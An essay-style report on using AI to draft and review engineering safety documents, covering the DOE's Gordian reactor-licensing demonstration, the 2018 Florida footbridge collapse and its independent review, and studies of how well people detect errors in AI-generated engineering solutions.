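Nuclear reactors require some of the most demanding safety documents. In the United States, the Department of Energy can authorise demonstration reactors, but a commercial plant normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A developer who moves from Department of Energy authorisation to an NRC licence has to rework the safety analysis to fit the NRC's requirements.

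In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a demonstration in which Gordian, an AI tool made by the New York company Everstar, converted the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licensing text. This took one day, and the Department estimates that a team would typically need four to six weeks. The text was chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application.

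Gordian retrieves passages from source documents, and a language model then writes text that cites them. The main sources, all written by experts, were the reactor's preliminary analysis, the safety analysis for the Idaho site and another for microreactor experiments. The tool could also search the NRC's document database and federal regulations. Experts wrote instructions for each step, in which they told the model to rely only on cited material, specified what each section should contain and included routines for the model to check its own work.

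An expert then reviewed the chapter for accuracy, missing information, consistency and style. A Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 usually means the first issued version of an engineering document, which engineers expect to revise. The assessment is good for a first draft, but it doesn't mean the chapter was ready to submit. In its announcement, the Department praises the chapter's quality, rigour and depth but doesn't mention the comparison to Revision 0 or say how many errors the expert found. Everstar (2026) refers to several expert reviewers, while the Department mentions one.

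The one-day figure covers only generating the document. The Department doesn't report how long the expert's review took or how long it would take to correct the draft, and a company would need to add both before comparing the total with four to six weeks.

### A safety limit in the wrong place

The same spokesperson identified one weakness in the results, saying Gordian needed to better distinguish a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. The distinction matters both technically and legally.

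Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at up to 750 °C, the safety limit is 900 °C, and the worst foreseeable disturbance adds 120 °C. A disturbance during normal operation would bring the coolant to at most 870 °C, which is below the limit. But if the licence chapter gives 900 °C as the top of the operating range, a plant that follows it could be running at 900 °C when the disturbance occurs, and the coolant could reach 1,020 °C.

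Checking the citations might not reveal this error. Both temperatures appear in the source documents, so the chapter can cite the right page for the right number and still give it the wrong role. The Department stresses that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred", which helps with calculated values, but this error can occur even when the calculation is correct. The error would do no harm by itself while operators kept the coolant at 750 °C, but it would become dangerous if someone wrote an operating procedure from the chapter.

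Gordian also reported missing, derived or inconsistent information in its sources. The Department sees this as an advantage, because such problems might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. That is plausible, and these reports may prove more valuable than the tool's speed. The announcement calls the tool's identification of missing information comprehensive but doesn't explain how anyone established this. Researchers could test this claim by planting 20 errors in the source documents and counting how many Gordian reports.

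The Department plans to have a reviewing agent compare generated documents with NRC guidance to confirm they are ready to submit, and to use a scoring scheme to grade confidence in Gordian's performance. According to Nuclear News, it also wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and a pilot programme using approved safety analyses from willing participants. The pilot would need a secure computing environment, whereas the demonstration used openly available documents.

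In *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the blogger fissionstack considers the demonstration thoughtful but objects that no common standard would distinguish it from a riskier system. The blogger argues that there is currently no formal basis for telling an NRC reviewer which version of the model wrote a section, whether its settings have changed since, or whether anyone can independently verify the planned reviewing agent's results. A more basic limit is that the writing and reviewing models may make the same mistakes, and a comparison with NRC guidance can't reveal a fault such as the shared level sensor if the source analysis missed it.

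### Whether a document can replace the reasoning

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf oppose any use of generative AI for licensing. They argue that regulators require a licence application so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers have to identify the hazards, weigh different designs and explain why the chosen one is safe, and the application records this reasoning. If a language model writes the application, the regulator may receive a convincing record of reasoning that nobody did.

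The heated tank example shows why this could matter even if the generated text is right. An engineer who traces the interlock's signal back to the shared sensor learns why the tank needs a second one, and can explain the danger if somebody later proposes removing it to save money. A generated analysis could also recommend the second sensor, but without anyone at the plant understanding why.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that even minute mistakes in licensing can have cascading and catastrophic consequences. This mostly describes how an error propagates, although small errors could also accumulate. Guerra and Khlaaf expect reviewers to miss subtle errors and omissions in convincing text because people tend to trust automated output. They think checking carefully enough to counter this would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. The AI Now Institute has since called on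 the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work (*Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*).

Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weak. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Both involved older models, and answering isolated questions is different from converting documents that the model can search. Guerra and Khlaaf contrast the low scores with the 95% to 99% reliability they say nuclear systems need, but the share of questions a model answers correctly is not comparable to the reliability of a cooling system.

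Guerra and Khlaaf report that a literature review by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found no substantiated evidence that language models can appropriately generate the arguments in a safety case, the structured justification that a system is safe enough. The review also found no studies of how such automation affects the people who supervise it. This supports caution, though a lack of studies doesn't prove that the tools fail.

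The developers mainly reply that people remain in charge. The Department describes a process in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Windows Report's *Microsoft Teams Up With U.S. Lab to Use AI* quotes Microsoft's Nelli Babayan as saying that drafts from an earlier project with a US laboratory are "created for human refinement". The Department also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which found that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review by up to 50% while improving accuracy and consistency.

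This is a reasonable reply for the demonstration itself. Experts had already analysed the reactor, and Gordian rearranged their results for another regulator, so much of the reasoning that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect had taken place. The reply will be weaker if the Department uses the same system to generate preliminary safety analyses, which Nuclear News reports is among its longer-term plans. One generated document could then become the source for another, and every citation in the second could be accurate even if nobody had thought through the first.

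Neither side has measured whether engineers who use such a tool leave more errors in the final document than engineers who don't. The Department has one converted chapter and a favourable expert review. Guerra and Khlaaf explain persuasively what licensing is for, but their report came out before the demonstration and does not assess Gordian. Researchers could test the question by giving two teams the same source documents with planted errors, letting only one team use the tool, and counting the errors left in each final version. They could also question both teams about the plant afterwards, since Guerra and Khlaaf are mainly concerned with what the engineers understand.

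### Reusing one agency's analysis at another

Companies and the government continue to expand their use of AI in reactor development. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, was awarded $60 million over three years. The project aims to halve development times and operating costs by using AI to design, license, build and run reactors, with people involved in each workflow. In November 2026, the reactor company NuScale Power (2026) announced that it was expanding its use of Gordian in licensing, quality assurance and other areas after a pilot. The company reports "efficiency gains" but gives no figures for time saved or errors made.

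In autumn 2026, the NRC also finalised a rule that makes it easier for applicants for commercial licences to reuse analyses and test data from demonstration programmes run by the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The NRC received nearly 140 public comments, and some commenters were concerned about the effect on independent evaluation. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that its safety requirements have not changed.

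Staff guidance covers how to prepare such an application. The final version took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the April draft would have let the NRC adjust the "focus and depth" of its technical review for features covered by an earlier authorisation.

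Avoiding duplicate work is sensible if the first review was sound. But if the Department's reviewers missed an error in a safety analysis, a tool like Gordian could carry it into the licence application with an accurate citation, and NRC staff might examine that section less closely because the Department had already approved it. Both agencies would then have accepted the design, though only the Department would have examined the faulty section in depth.

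The NRC also has fewer experienced people to do these reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost very senior staff and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the NRC hopes AI can help its remaining staff, and that its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants technical reviewers to find relevant information faster. The agency's internal chatbot already answers questions using NRC documents. A new reviewer could use it to look up how the agency handled a similar design, but would still need to suspect a problem before knowing what to ask.

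## The Florida footbridge: an independent review that missed the fault

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. AI played no part in its design, but the case is relevant because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented the independent design review in detail in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019). The reviewer worked for a different company from the designers, built his own computer model and certified the plans, but did not check the joint that failed.

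### The joint that failed

The main span was 174 feet (53 metres) long and weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019) by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. It was a truss, a frame of straight members that meet at joints called nodes. Most truss bridges are steel and have a truss along each side, but this one was concrete and had a single row of members down the middle, between the deck and a canopy overhead. The NTSB found no other bridge like it. If one member or node failed, no other could take over its load.

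At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 came down to the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees and met an upright, member 12. The bridge's weight pushed along the diagonal. Part of this force pressed the diagonal down onto the deck, and part pushed it outward, toward the end of the deck. Because the angle was shallow, the outward force was about 1.6 times the downward force.

The builders had cast the deck first, let it harden and then cast the members on top, which left a joint between the two layers of concrete. Steel bars through the joint and friction had to stop the diagonal from sliding. The design company, FIGG, used the standard formula for such joints, which with its assumptions about the concrete surface becomes

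$$V = 0.9\,(A f + P)$$

where $V$ is the joint's capacity, $A$ is the cross-section of the steel bars, $f$ is the strength of the steel and $P$ is the pressing force. The factor of 0.9 is a safety reduction.

### Two errors in one calculation

FIGG put the demand on the joint, which is the sliding force, at 978 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or about 4.4 kilonewtons). After the collapse, Federal Highway Administration engineers used four separate models and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips, nearly twice as much.

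FIGG also overestimated the capacity. The bars contributed 288 kips and FIGG's pressing force was 1,233, so the formula gave 0.9 × (288 + 1,233) = 1,369 kips. FIGG had calculated that pressing force by increasing the weight of the bridge by 25% and adding temporary loads such as pedestrians. These assumptions are cautious for calculating demand but unsafe for capacity, because extra weight adds friction. The Highway Administration left out the increase and got a pressing force of 967 kips and a capacity of 1,130.

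Because the safety factor divides capacity by demand, the two errors multiply. Using the average of the four later models for the demand, the safety factors are:

| | Demand of 978 kips (FIGG) | Demand of 1,826 kips (later check) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 1,369 kips (FIGG) | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Capacity of 1,130 kips (later check) | 1.16 | 0.62 |

Unlike the hanger with five small errors, this joint would have been inadequate because of the demand error alone, and the capacity error made it worse. The loads in these figures include the design code's margins, so a joint with a factor below 1 violates the code but won't necessarily collapse. The matching node at the south end had an even lower factor, about 0.46, but it held because the concrete around it was thicker.

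FIGG's own files contained a much better value for the demand. The company had four computer models of the bridge, and the one that covered both of its planned spans gave a sliding force of 1,990 kips. FIGG took the demand from two of the other models instead, and the NTSB could not determine why. Yet the pressing force of 1,233 kips came from the two-span model. Both forces result from the same push along the same diagonal, so either one can be calculated from the other:

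$$\frac{1{,}233}{\tan 31.79^\circ} \approx 1{,}990$$

A reviewer could have found this mismatch with a pocket calculator. But checking each force only against its own printout would have confirmed both, because each was a real result from one of FIGG's models.

The node had other weaknesses. FIGG's calculation assumed that the builders would roughen the surface of the hardened deck, but the drawings of this joint didn't specify this. Four pipe sleeves and a drain pipe ran through the concrete. When the first crack formed, it bypassed two of the eight main bars meant to hold the joint. The NTSB concludes that the node would not have had enough capacity even with a roughened surface. According to the Highway Administration, the joint needed about 18 square inches of steel and had 4.8.

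### What the reviewer checked

Florida's rules required an independent review because the bridge was an unusual type. The state's design manual requires the reviewer to verify the design with different programs and methods, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices for the review and had not included an outside reviewer in its price. In June 2016, the Florida Department of Transportation told FIGG that a separate company had to do it.

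When FIGG asked for bids, the engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the work for $61,000 and in seven weeks instead of ten, with no change to the written scope. It also told FIGG that the state had approved it for complex concrete bridges, but the state had turned down its application in 2013 because its engineers had not documented enough experience. A technical error had put the firm on the state's online list anyway, and FIGG did not obtain the official approval letter.

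Louis Berger's engineer modelled the whole bridge in its finished form but did not analyse the nodes or the stages of construction. He later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the budget and time for it. He also said the construction stages were outside his scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the scope in the contract, and the design standards that applied to the review required a check of the construction stages.

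OSHA's investigators accepted that the small fee had limited the scope of Louis Berger's review, according to the construction magazine ENR's *How Berger's Peer Review Role Figures in Potential Bridge Collapse Settlement*. But they argued that FIGG knew the intermediate stages were unchecked, because Louis Berger had based its scope of work on the resources FIGG allowed. The university and the state may not have known this.

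Leaving out the construction stages mattered as much as leaving out the nodes. In the finished bridge, a tower and a second span beside node 11/12 would have helped hold the diagonal in place. Without them, the main span stood alone and the joint had to resist the full sliding force. The reviewer's model therefore included support that the bridge did not yet have when it fell.

Louis Berger signed certificates for the foundations and supports in September 2016 and for the main structure in February 2017. The firm certified that an independent review had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. It listed no exceptions, so a reader could not tell that the nodes and construction stages were unchecked. The state had also let FIGG submit nearly complete plans for the main structure without the review documents, which removed an earlier chance to notice the gap.

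### Nineteen days of cracks

Workers cast the main span beside the road, on temporary supports. On 24 February 2018, they removed the supports, which was in effect a system check because the span had to carry its own weight for the first time. During the removal, they heard a loud crack and found damage at node 11/12.

Bolton, Perez and Associates, which inspected the construction, sent photographs of the cracks and asked whether the designers had expected them. FIGG replied that the builder, MCM, should seal the ones at member 11. On 10 March, transporters carried the span to its piers. Workers then released the steel rods that had squeezed member 11's concrete together for the move, as planned, and the cracks grew much worse. MCM sent more photographs two days later and asked for an immediate response. FIGG answered the next morning that it did not see a safety issue, and it repeated this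 up to the day of the collapse.

Engineers often accept cracks of up to 0.4 millimetres in reinforced concrete. The cracks at this node were more than 40 times as wide. FIGG's remedy was to tighten the rods again, since the cracks had been smaller before the rods were released. But the rods pulled along the sloping diagonal, so each kip of pressing force they added came with 1.6 kips of sliding force and, by FIGG's formula, only 0.9 kips of capacity to resist it. Tightening the rods also could not return the cracked concrete to its earlier condition, and the span now rested on different supports.

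On the morning of 15 March, FIGG presented its plan to the university, the state, MCM and Bolton, Perez. The inspectors asked for reviews of the repair work, including an independent one, before it began. FIGG's engineer in charge did not consider the tightening a change to the design, so no independent reviewer checked it. The span fell at 1:46 that afternoon, just after workers tightened the rods, while traffic waited at a red light underneath.

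Everyone at the meeting knew about the cracks, but nobody closed the road. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, writes in a statement attached to the NTSB report that each organisation seems to have reasoned that the bridge must be safe if the engineer in charge thought so.

### What the review had and what it lacked

An effective review needs reviewers who work independently of the designer's model and know the type of structure. It also needs a scope that includes connections and intermediate stages, enough time, and the authority to stop the work. A review that meets some of these conditions can still fail because it lacks others.

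The review came closest to meeting the condition of independence. Louis Berger was a separate company, and its engineer used his own model and different software. If he had calculated the sliding force at the joint for the span standing alone, he would probably have noticed that FIGG's value was far too low. But FIGG chose and paid Louis Berger after asking for competing prices. This affected how much the engineer checked, although it gave FIGG no control over his results.

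Louis Berger did not meet the state's standard for competence, which required at least three engineers with five years' experience each in designing complex concrete bridges. This may not be why the review omitted the connections, since the reviewer told investigators he had wanted to analyse them. But a more experienced engineer might have realised how dangerous it was to skip them in a bridge that had no backup if a node failed, and refused to sign.

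The most direct explanation is the gap in the review's scope. Florida's manual required the reviewer to confirm the design results but did not specifically require a check of every node. The NTSB concludes that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse. This is uncertain because the reviewer also failed to check the construction stages, which the standards did require.

The reviewer blamed the shortage of time and money, but he gave this explanation after six people had died, and it is only partly convincing. Once the forces are known, the formula for the joint takes minutes to apply, and the main span had only 11 nodes. Modelling each stage of construction takes much longer, so the three lost weeks could have made a real difference to that work.

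Authority was a problem mainly after the review. Louis Berger could have withheld its certificate, but once it had signed, it had no part in judging the cracks. The inspectors at Bolton, Perez had asked for a review of the repair, and on paper the firm had the same authority as the state's own project administrator. Several organisations could have started the process of closing the road, but Bolton, Perez could not close it without the state and the university.

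### How often checking catches design errors

One collapse can show how a review fails, but not how often reviews succeed. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) tried to measure this for three kinds of check. In self-checking, designers look over their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer goes through the calculations. In overview checking, an engineer judges whether the overall result is reasonable.

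Stewart and Melchers studied self-checking using engineering students' reassessments of their own exam answers. For the other two kinds of checking, they surveyed practising engineers. They fitted mathematical models of how the size of an error, the time available and the checker's experience affect a check. Fairly simple models could describe parts of the process, but the data were limited and they called their results preliminary. Students' reassessments of exam answers are also weak evidence of how professionals check a bridge.

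*Error Control in Member Design* simulates the design of a rafter for a steel-framed building, including human errors and checks. In the simulation, checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most, and two separate checks often almost eliminated failures from human error. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check catches, two independent checks at 0.6 miss 16% of errors, and two at 0.9 miss 1%. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure what real checkers catch.

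The Florida review also shows why such a figure can mislead. If a check catches 80% of the errors in the parts it covers, but covers only three quarters of the design, it catches 60% of all errors, assuming they are spread evenly. A second, independent check of the same parts raises this to 72%, and further checks of those parts can't raise it above 75%. The Florida review did not cover node 11/12, so the reviewer's skill at finding errors made no difference there.

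According to the simulation study, researchers can't experiment on real projects. But they could give professional checkers old designs with planted errors, as the AEC-Bench researchers did with AI agents, and vary the time allowed.

### Rules on who checks and what they check

Other countries have stricter rules about who checks designs. In Germany, a state-recognised checking engineer examines the structural calculations for many larger buildings, usually on behalf of the building authority. An official scale sets the fee, so the designer can't choose the cheapest reviewer. For major roads in the UK, the most complex structures need a "category 3" check, in which a separate organisation does its own calculations. The designer and the road authority settle the basis of the design and the level of checking before detailed design begins. Both systems would have addressed some of the weaknesses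 in Florida, but neither guarantees that the checker will examine every node at every stage.

Florida changed its law in July 2019. The state's transportation department must now review the plans for any project on, over or under its land, whoever pays for it. In October 2019, the NTSB also recommended that the department:

- require independent reviewers of unusual bridges to verify the calculations for all nodal forces
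- ask for proof of the reviewer's qualifications before accepting a certificate
- monitor and inspect unusual bridges that local agencies build
- require the designer, inspector, builder or owner to close the bridge and the road as soon as structural cracks appear.

The summary of the NTSB report describes the recommendation on reviews as covering both nodes and construction stages, but the recommendation itself mentions only nodes. None of the recommendations addresses the fee or the designer's freedom to choose the reviewer, so a future reviewer could face the same pressure on price, though with a clearer list of what to check.

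### When designs arrive faster than reviewers can check them

AI could increase the pressure that Louis Berger's engineer described. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to review a bridge properly, so it can review about five a year. If AI helps designers produce ten bridges a year, somebody has to hire a second team, let designs wait, or cut each review to five weeks. Shortening the reviews costs the least in the short term, and it is the hardest option to notice because the certificate can look the same.

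Researchers do not seem to have measured how structural reviewers' detection rate falls as their workload grows. Stewart and Melchers included time in their models, but they studied how individual checks work, not the effect of a backlog of designs. The Florida reviewer's account is direct evidence that a tight budget can narrow a review, but it comes from one person with an obvious interest in that explanation.

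One safeguard is to require reviewers to list their calculations on the certificate. For the footbridge, the reviewer could have entered their own values for demand and capacity in a table with a row for each of the 11 nodes and a column for each construction stage. An empty column would have shown state officials that nobody had checked the span standing alone. A similar table would work for an AI-generated design and would make it harder to shorten a review without telling anyone.

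A short program could also calculate the safety factor of every node in every model and report the lowest. It would have to take the sliding and pressing forces for each calculation from the same model, because FIGG's mismatch arose from combining forces from different models. Checking only the largest sliding force would not be enough, because the pressing force also changes from stage to stage. An engineer would still have to decide which stages to model and check whether the supports in each model match those on site.

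Reviewers also need to know where each number came from. The NTSB criticises FIGG's calculations for giving too little detail, so the Highway Administration could not identify the exact source of the error in the demand. An AI system that drafts calculations could easily record the model, construction stage and load assumptions behind every force, which would be tedious for a person. A reviewer could then quickly see when two forces in the same formula came from different models.

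Faster drafting also makes it easier to change a design after the review. The footbridge's designers moved its north supports by 11 feet to make room for a bus lane, and the state did not require another review because the structural design stayed the same. With AI, a designer might make dozens of such revisions, and a program could compare each version with the certified one and list every altered value. But that comparison would not have caught the footbridge's last change, because the plan to tighten the rods again was in an email and not on the drawings.

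## What a human reviewer needs to know

Waterline Development, a water desalination startup, had to choose between two electrode materials, carbon cloth and cast carbon. The team members did not have doctorates in the field, so they read academic papers and used language models such as Grok and ChatGPT to check their findings. They chose carbon cloth, then spent four months and $200,000 establishing that it would not work beyond pilot scale and that cast carbon was better.

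The company gave this account to the technology news site The Register, and Briefly's *Water company spins out homegrown AI after LLMs failed it* reproduces part of the interview. The language models were only part of the reason the team chose carbon cloth. It was easy to buy and common in academic papers, including the Stanford dissertation behind the first prototypes, so the team might have chosen it anyway. The founders also have a commercial interest in the story, because the company they now run, Rozum (2026), sells a tool they built at Waterline to cross-check the answers of several models.

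### Why one specialist could miss the problem

According to the interview, the models took statistics from papers in different fields and combined them in ways that looked plausible. One was the lifespan of a carbon electrode in a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The number could be accurate for a capacitor, which is usually sealed, but salty water flows through a desalination cell and may wear out its electrodes much sooner. A capacitor specialist would recognise the lifespan as normal, and a water treatment specialist might not know that it came from a capacitor. The anchor bolt had the same kind of mismatch, because it held its load only in concrete thicker than the slab.

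The cloth turned out to conduct electricity poorly, hold water in a way that affected salt removal, and wear out too soon. An electrical engineer, a process engineer and a materials scientist would probably each have worried about a different one of these problems.

A small prototype can also hide such a problem. Suppose current enters a sheet of electrode along one edge and leaves it evenly over the whole surface. The voltage lost along the sheet is

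$$\Delta V = \tfrac{1}{2}\, j R L^2$$

where $j$ is the current per unit of area, $R$ is the resistance of a square piece of the sheet and $L$ is its length. If a 10-centimetre prototype loses 0.02 volts, a 50-centimetre sheet loses 25 times as much, or 0.5 volts. (The numbers are invented.) Many cells that remove salt with charged carbon electrodes run at around 1.2 volts, so the far end of the large sheet would do much less work. A chemist could test the prototype thoroughly and see no sign of this.

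### Four kinds of knowledge

Reviewers need to know the rules of the discipline, such as the limits in a building code. They also need to know what other disciplines assume, which magnitudes are plausible, and how similar systems have failed. An engineer can be an expert in the rules and still know little about the rest.

Suppose an AI system designs a roof that carries a large cooling fan. (These numbers are also invented.) The beams span 8 metres and sag 9 millimetres under the permanent weight. The building code allows a sag of 1/360 of the span, or 22 millimetres, so the beams pass. The fan turns six times a second, and any imbalance shakes its base at the same rate. The manufacturer guarantees low vibration on a rigid base.

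A beam with evenly spread weight has a natural frequency of about

$$f \approx \frac{18}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the sag in millimetres and $f$ is in cycles per second. For a sag of 9 millimetres, this gives six cycles per second, which is exactly the frequency of the fan. If the roof has 3% of the damping that would stop it from swinging at all, it moves about 1/(2 × 0.03) = 17 times as far as it would if the same force pushed it slowly.

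A reviewer who knows only the sag limit approves this roof. A reviewer who also knows that fan manufacturers assume a rigid base asks how rigid the roof is. Someone familiar with typical frequencies knows that long roof beams often vibrate at a few cycles per second and that a slow fan turns in the same range. An engineer who has seen a fan shake a building begins by asking for the fan's speed.

If the installers also fit the wrong pulley and the fan turns only 270 times a minute, the roof shakes far less during the first test. The problem appears months later, when a technician fits the right pulley. An engineer who has seen this happen would measure the fan's speed during the test.

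The table shows how far each kind of knowledge can expose the four ways in which errors combine. The entries are judgements based on the examples so far, not measurements:

| Knowledge | Accumulation | Interaction | Propagation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of one discipline | Only if an item breaks a rule | Rarely, since each part complies | Only if the value breaks a rule | Rarely |
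| Assumptions of other disciplines | Sometimes, by revealing a forgotten load | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer asks where a value came from | Sometimes |
| Plausible magnitudes | Yes, if the total is far off | Sometimes | Yes, if the value is far off | Rarely, since the result looks normal |
| Past failures | Yes, for loads that designers often forget | Yes, for known patterns | Sometimes, for values that often go out of date | Yes, by suggesting a different test |

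A sense of magnitude works best on large errors in a final result. The steel hanger's five errors left it 41% weaker than calculated, and an engineer who had designed many hangers might have noticed that it looked thin. The slab with 22 bars instead of 24 had only 7% too little steel, which nobody would notice without counting the bars. Knowledge of past failures helps only with designs similar to earlier ones. The Florida footbridge was an unusual type, and the reviewing firm also lacked the required experience.

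The members of a team can each hold part of this knowledge, but they have to exchange it. A structural engineer and a ventilation engineer could both approve the fan roof if each looked only at their own drawings. One remedy is to list every interface and state, in numbers, what each side needs from the other. For the roof, one line would be enough, such as a natural frequency of at least 12 cycles per second.

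### A slab with less than half its steel

CROSS (Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety) collects voluntary reports of problems from people who design and build structures, and publishes them anonymously. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a report about a domestic project in which the walls did not line up from one floor to the next, so the first-floor slab had to carry the weight of the upper walls sideways to its supports.

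To save time, the designers entered the masonry walls into their software as thin concrete walls. The software treated these as stiff beams, which made the slab appear to bend less and need less steel. The finished slab had less than half the reinforcement it required. It cracked and needed significant strengthening.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. The stiffness of a rectangular section in bending is proportional to its width times the cube of its height. Take a concrete wall 0.1 metres thick and 2.5 metres high, on a strip of slab 3 metres wide and 0.25 metres thick. The wall is about 33 times as stiff as the slab:

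$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.5^3}{3 \times 0.25^3} \approx 33$$

If the wall and the slab bend together, the software assigns about 97% of the load to the wall. A real masonry wall may crack instead of carrying that load, and its weight then rests on the slab.

Knowing the rules for concrete would not have been enough to find this error, because the steel could be correct for the forces on the printout. According to Livesey, nobody checked the model's results or the idea behind it, did a basic hand calculation, or reviewed the model independently. No experienced engineer looked over the final drawings. A hand calculation that treated the walls only as load on the slab would have shown that the slab needed far more steel.

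Such mistakes are common in the reports. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) summarises a review by the Institution of Structural Engineers, a UK-based professional body, of more than 900 of them. Digital processes played a part in 43%. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in digital building models for 13%, and incorrect use of monitoring methods for 8%. Lockhart often links the calculation errors to inconsistent calculations and assumptions.

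These percentages don't measure how often digital work goes wrong, because people choose which problems to report and the review doesn't count the projects that went well. They also concern digital tools in general, not AI. But reviewers who lack decades of practice can learn about past failures from the reports. A younger engineer who has read the slab report, for example, will know to ask how the software treats a wall. Livesey writes that the same themes, including poor communication, weak checking and gaps in competence, have recurred for twenty years.

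### Students judging short AI solutions

How well people notice errors in AI-generated engineering work is a separate question from what they know. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1. The problems came from standard multiple-choice tests of introductory physics. Each solution gave an answer with a brief explanation, and two of the four were wrong:

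| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). The paper contradicts itself when describing this comparison, but the counts show the students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones.

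False alarms would cause trouble in a real review, where most items are correct. Suppose a reviewer with the same two rates checks 100 calculations, of which 5 are wrong. On average, they would flag 4.6 of the wrong ones and 20 of the 95 correct ones. About four out of five flags would be false alarms, and a busy team might start to ignore the flags.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (rank correlation −0.364, p = 0.025). Those who were more confident in their ability to detect AI errors also did somewhat worse, but this result was weaker (−0.301, p = 0.066). The score in these correlations counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so the correlations don't show that frequent users trust AI too much. Frequent users might instead have been too suspicious, or weaker at physics.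 The sample was also small and came from one university.

The students' task was far easier than reviewing a design. Each problem fit on a screen, tested a basic concept and had one right answer among a few choices. No student had to compare two documents, find a missing item or work out whether several small errors mattered together. The 92% success rate at rejecting a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer would find the shared sensor on the heated tank.

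Deutsch and Oca also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues that used less tidy material, ChatGPT's answers to questions from a programming forum. More than half of the answers contained errors, and participants failed to notice them in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations because these were clear and sounded professional. ChatGPT has improved since then, but making fewer errors doesn't make them easier to notice in answers that sound professional.

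### A mechanics exam with errors on purpose

Training might help. Rape tried this in a strength of materials course at Pennsylvania State University (*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, 2026). On two exams, 24 students solved half the problems themselves and critiqued Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the other half. Some of these solutions contained deliberate errors, and the students did not know how correct each one was meant to be.

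On average, the students scored 21.15 out of 25 for critiques and 19.10 for solving problems. They scored higher on critiques for seven of the eight questions. The exception was a question about stress concentrations, where the instructor judged the solution being critiqued to have a fundamental flaw. On that question, they averaged 18 for critiques and 21.25 for solving the problem. This may mean students find a wrong method harder to detect than a wrong detail, but it was one question with 12 students in each group.

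Students earned points for their reasoning and for the correct approach as well as for finding errors, so the scores are not detection rates. The results are preliminary, and without a comparison group, the course could not show whether practice in critique made the students better reviewers.

One of Rape's examples shows how hard it is to produce a reliable set of planted errors. The problem involves a loaded beam supported by two identical rods of diameter $d$. Rape asked the model to solve it 85% correctly, with several errors, and to list the errors separately. The model used $d^2$ for the cross-sectional area of a rod instead of $\pi d^2/4$, and wrote in its list that this makes the stresses 1.27 times too large. But $d^2$ is larger than the true area, so the calculated stresses are about 21% too small, which makes the rods look safer than they are.

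The list has other faults. It includes a sign error in the balance of moments, but the "correct" equation is the original with every sign reversed, so the two are equivalent. It also claims that both rods stretch equally. In the solution, one rod is four times as far from the pin as the other, so it has to stretch four times as much when the beam turns. Since the rods are identical, it also carries four times the force. Taking moments about the pin, with $F$ as the force in the nearer rod and $a$ as its distance from the pin, gives

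$$F a + 4F \cdot 4a = P \cdot 2a$$

The nearer rod therefore carries 2/17 of the load and the farther one 8/17, or 0.47$P$. The AI solution gives the farther rod only 0.33$P$. If an engineer had used the AI solution to calculate a safety factor of 1.6 for that rod, the true factor would be 1.26 with only the area wrong, 1.13 with only the force wrong, and 0.89 with both wrong.

For a reviewer, the direction of an error matters as much as its presence. A student could earn points just for noticing that the area formula is wrong, but a reviewer also needs to work out how the mistake affects the rod.

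### Automation bias

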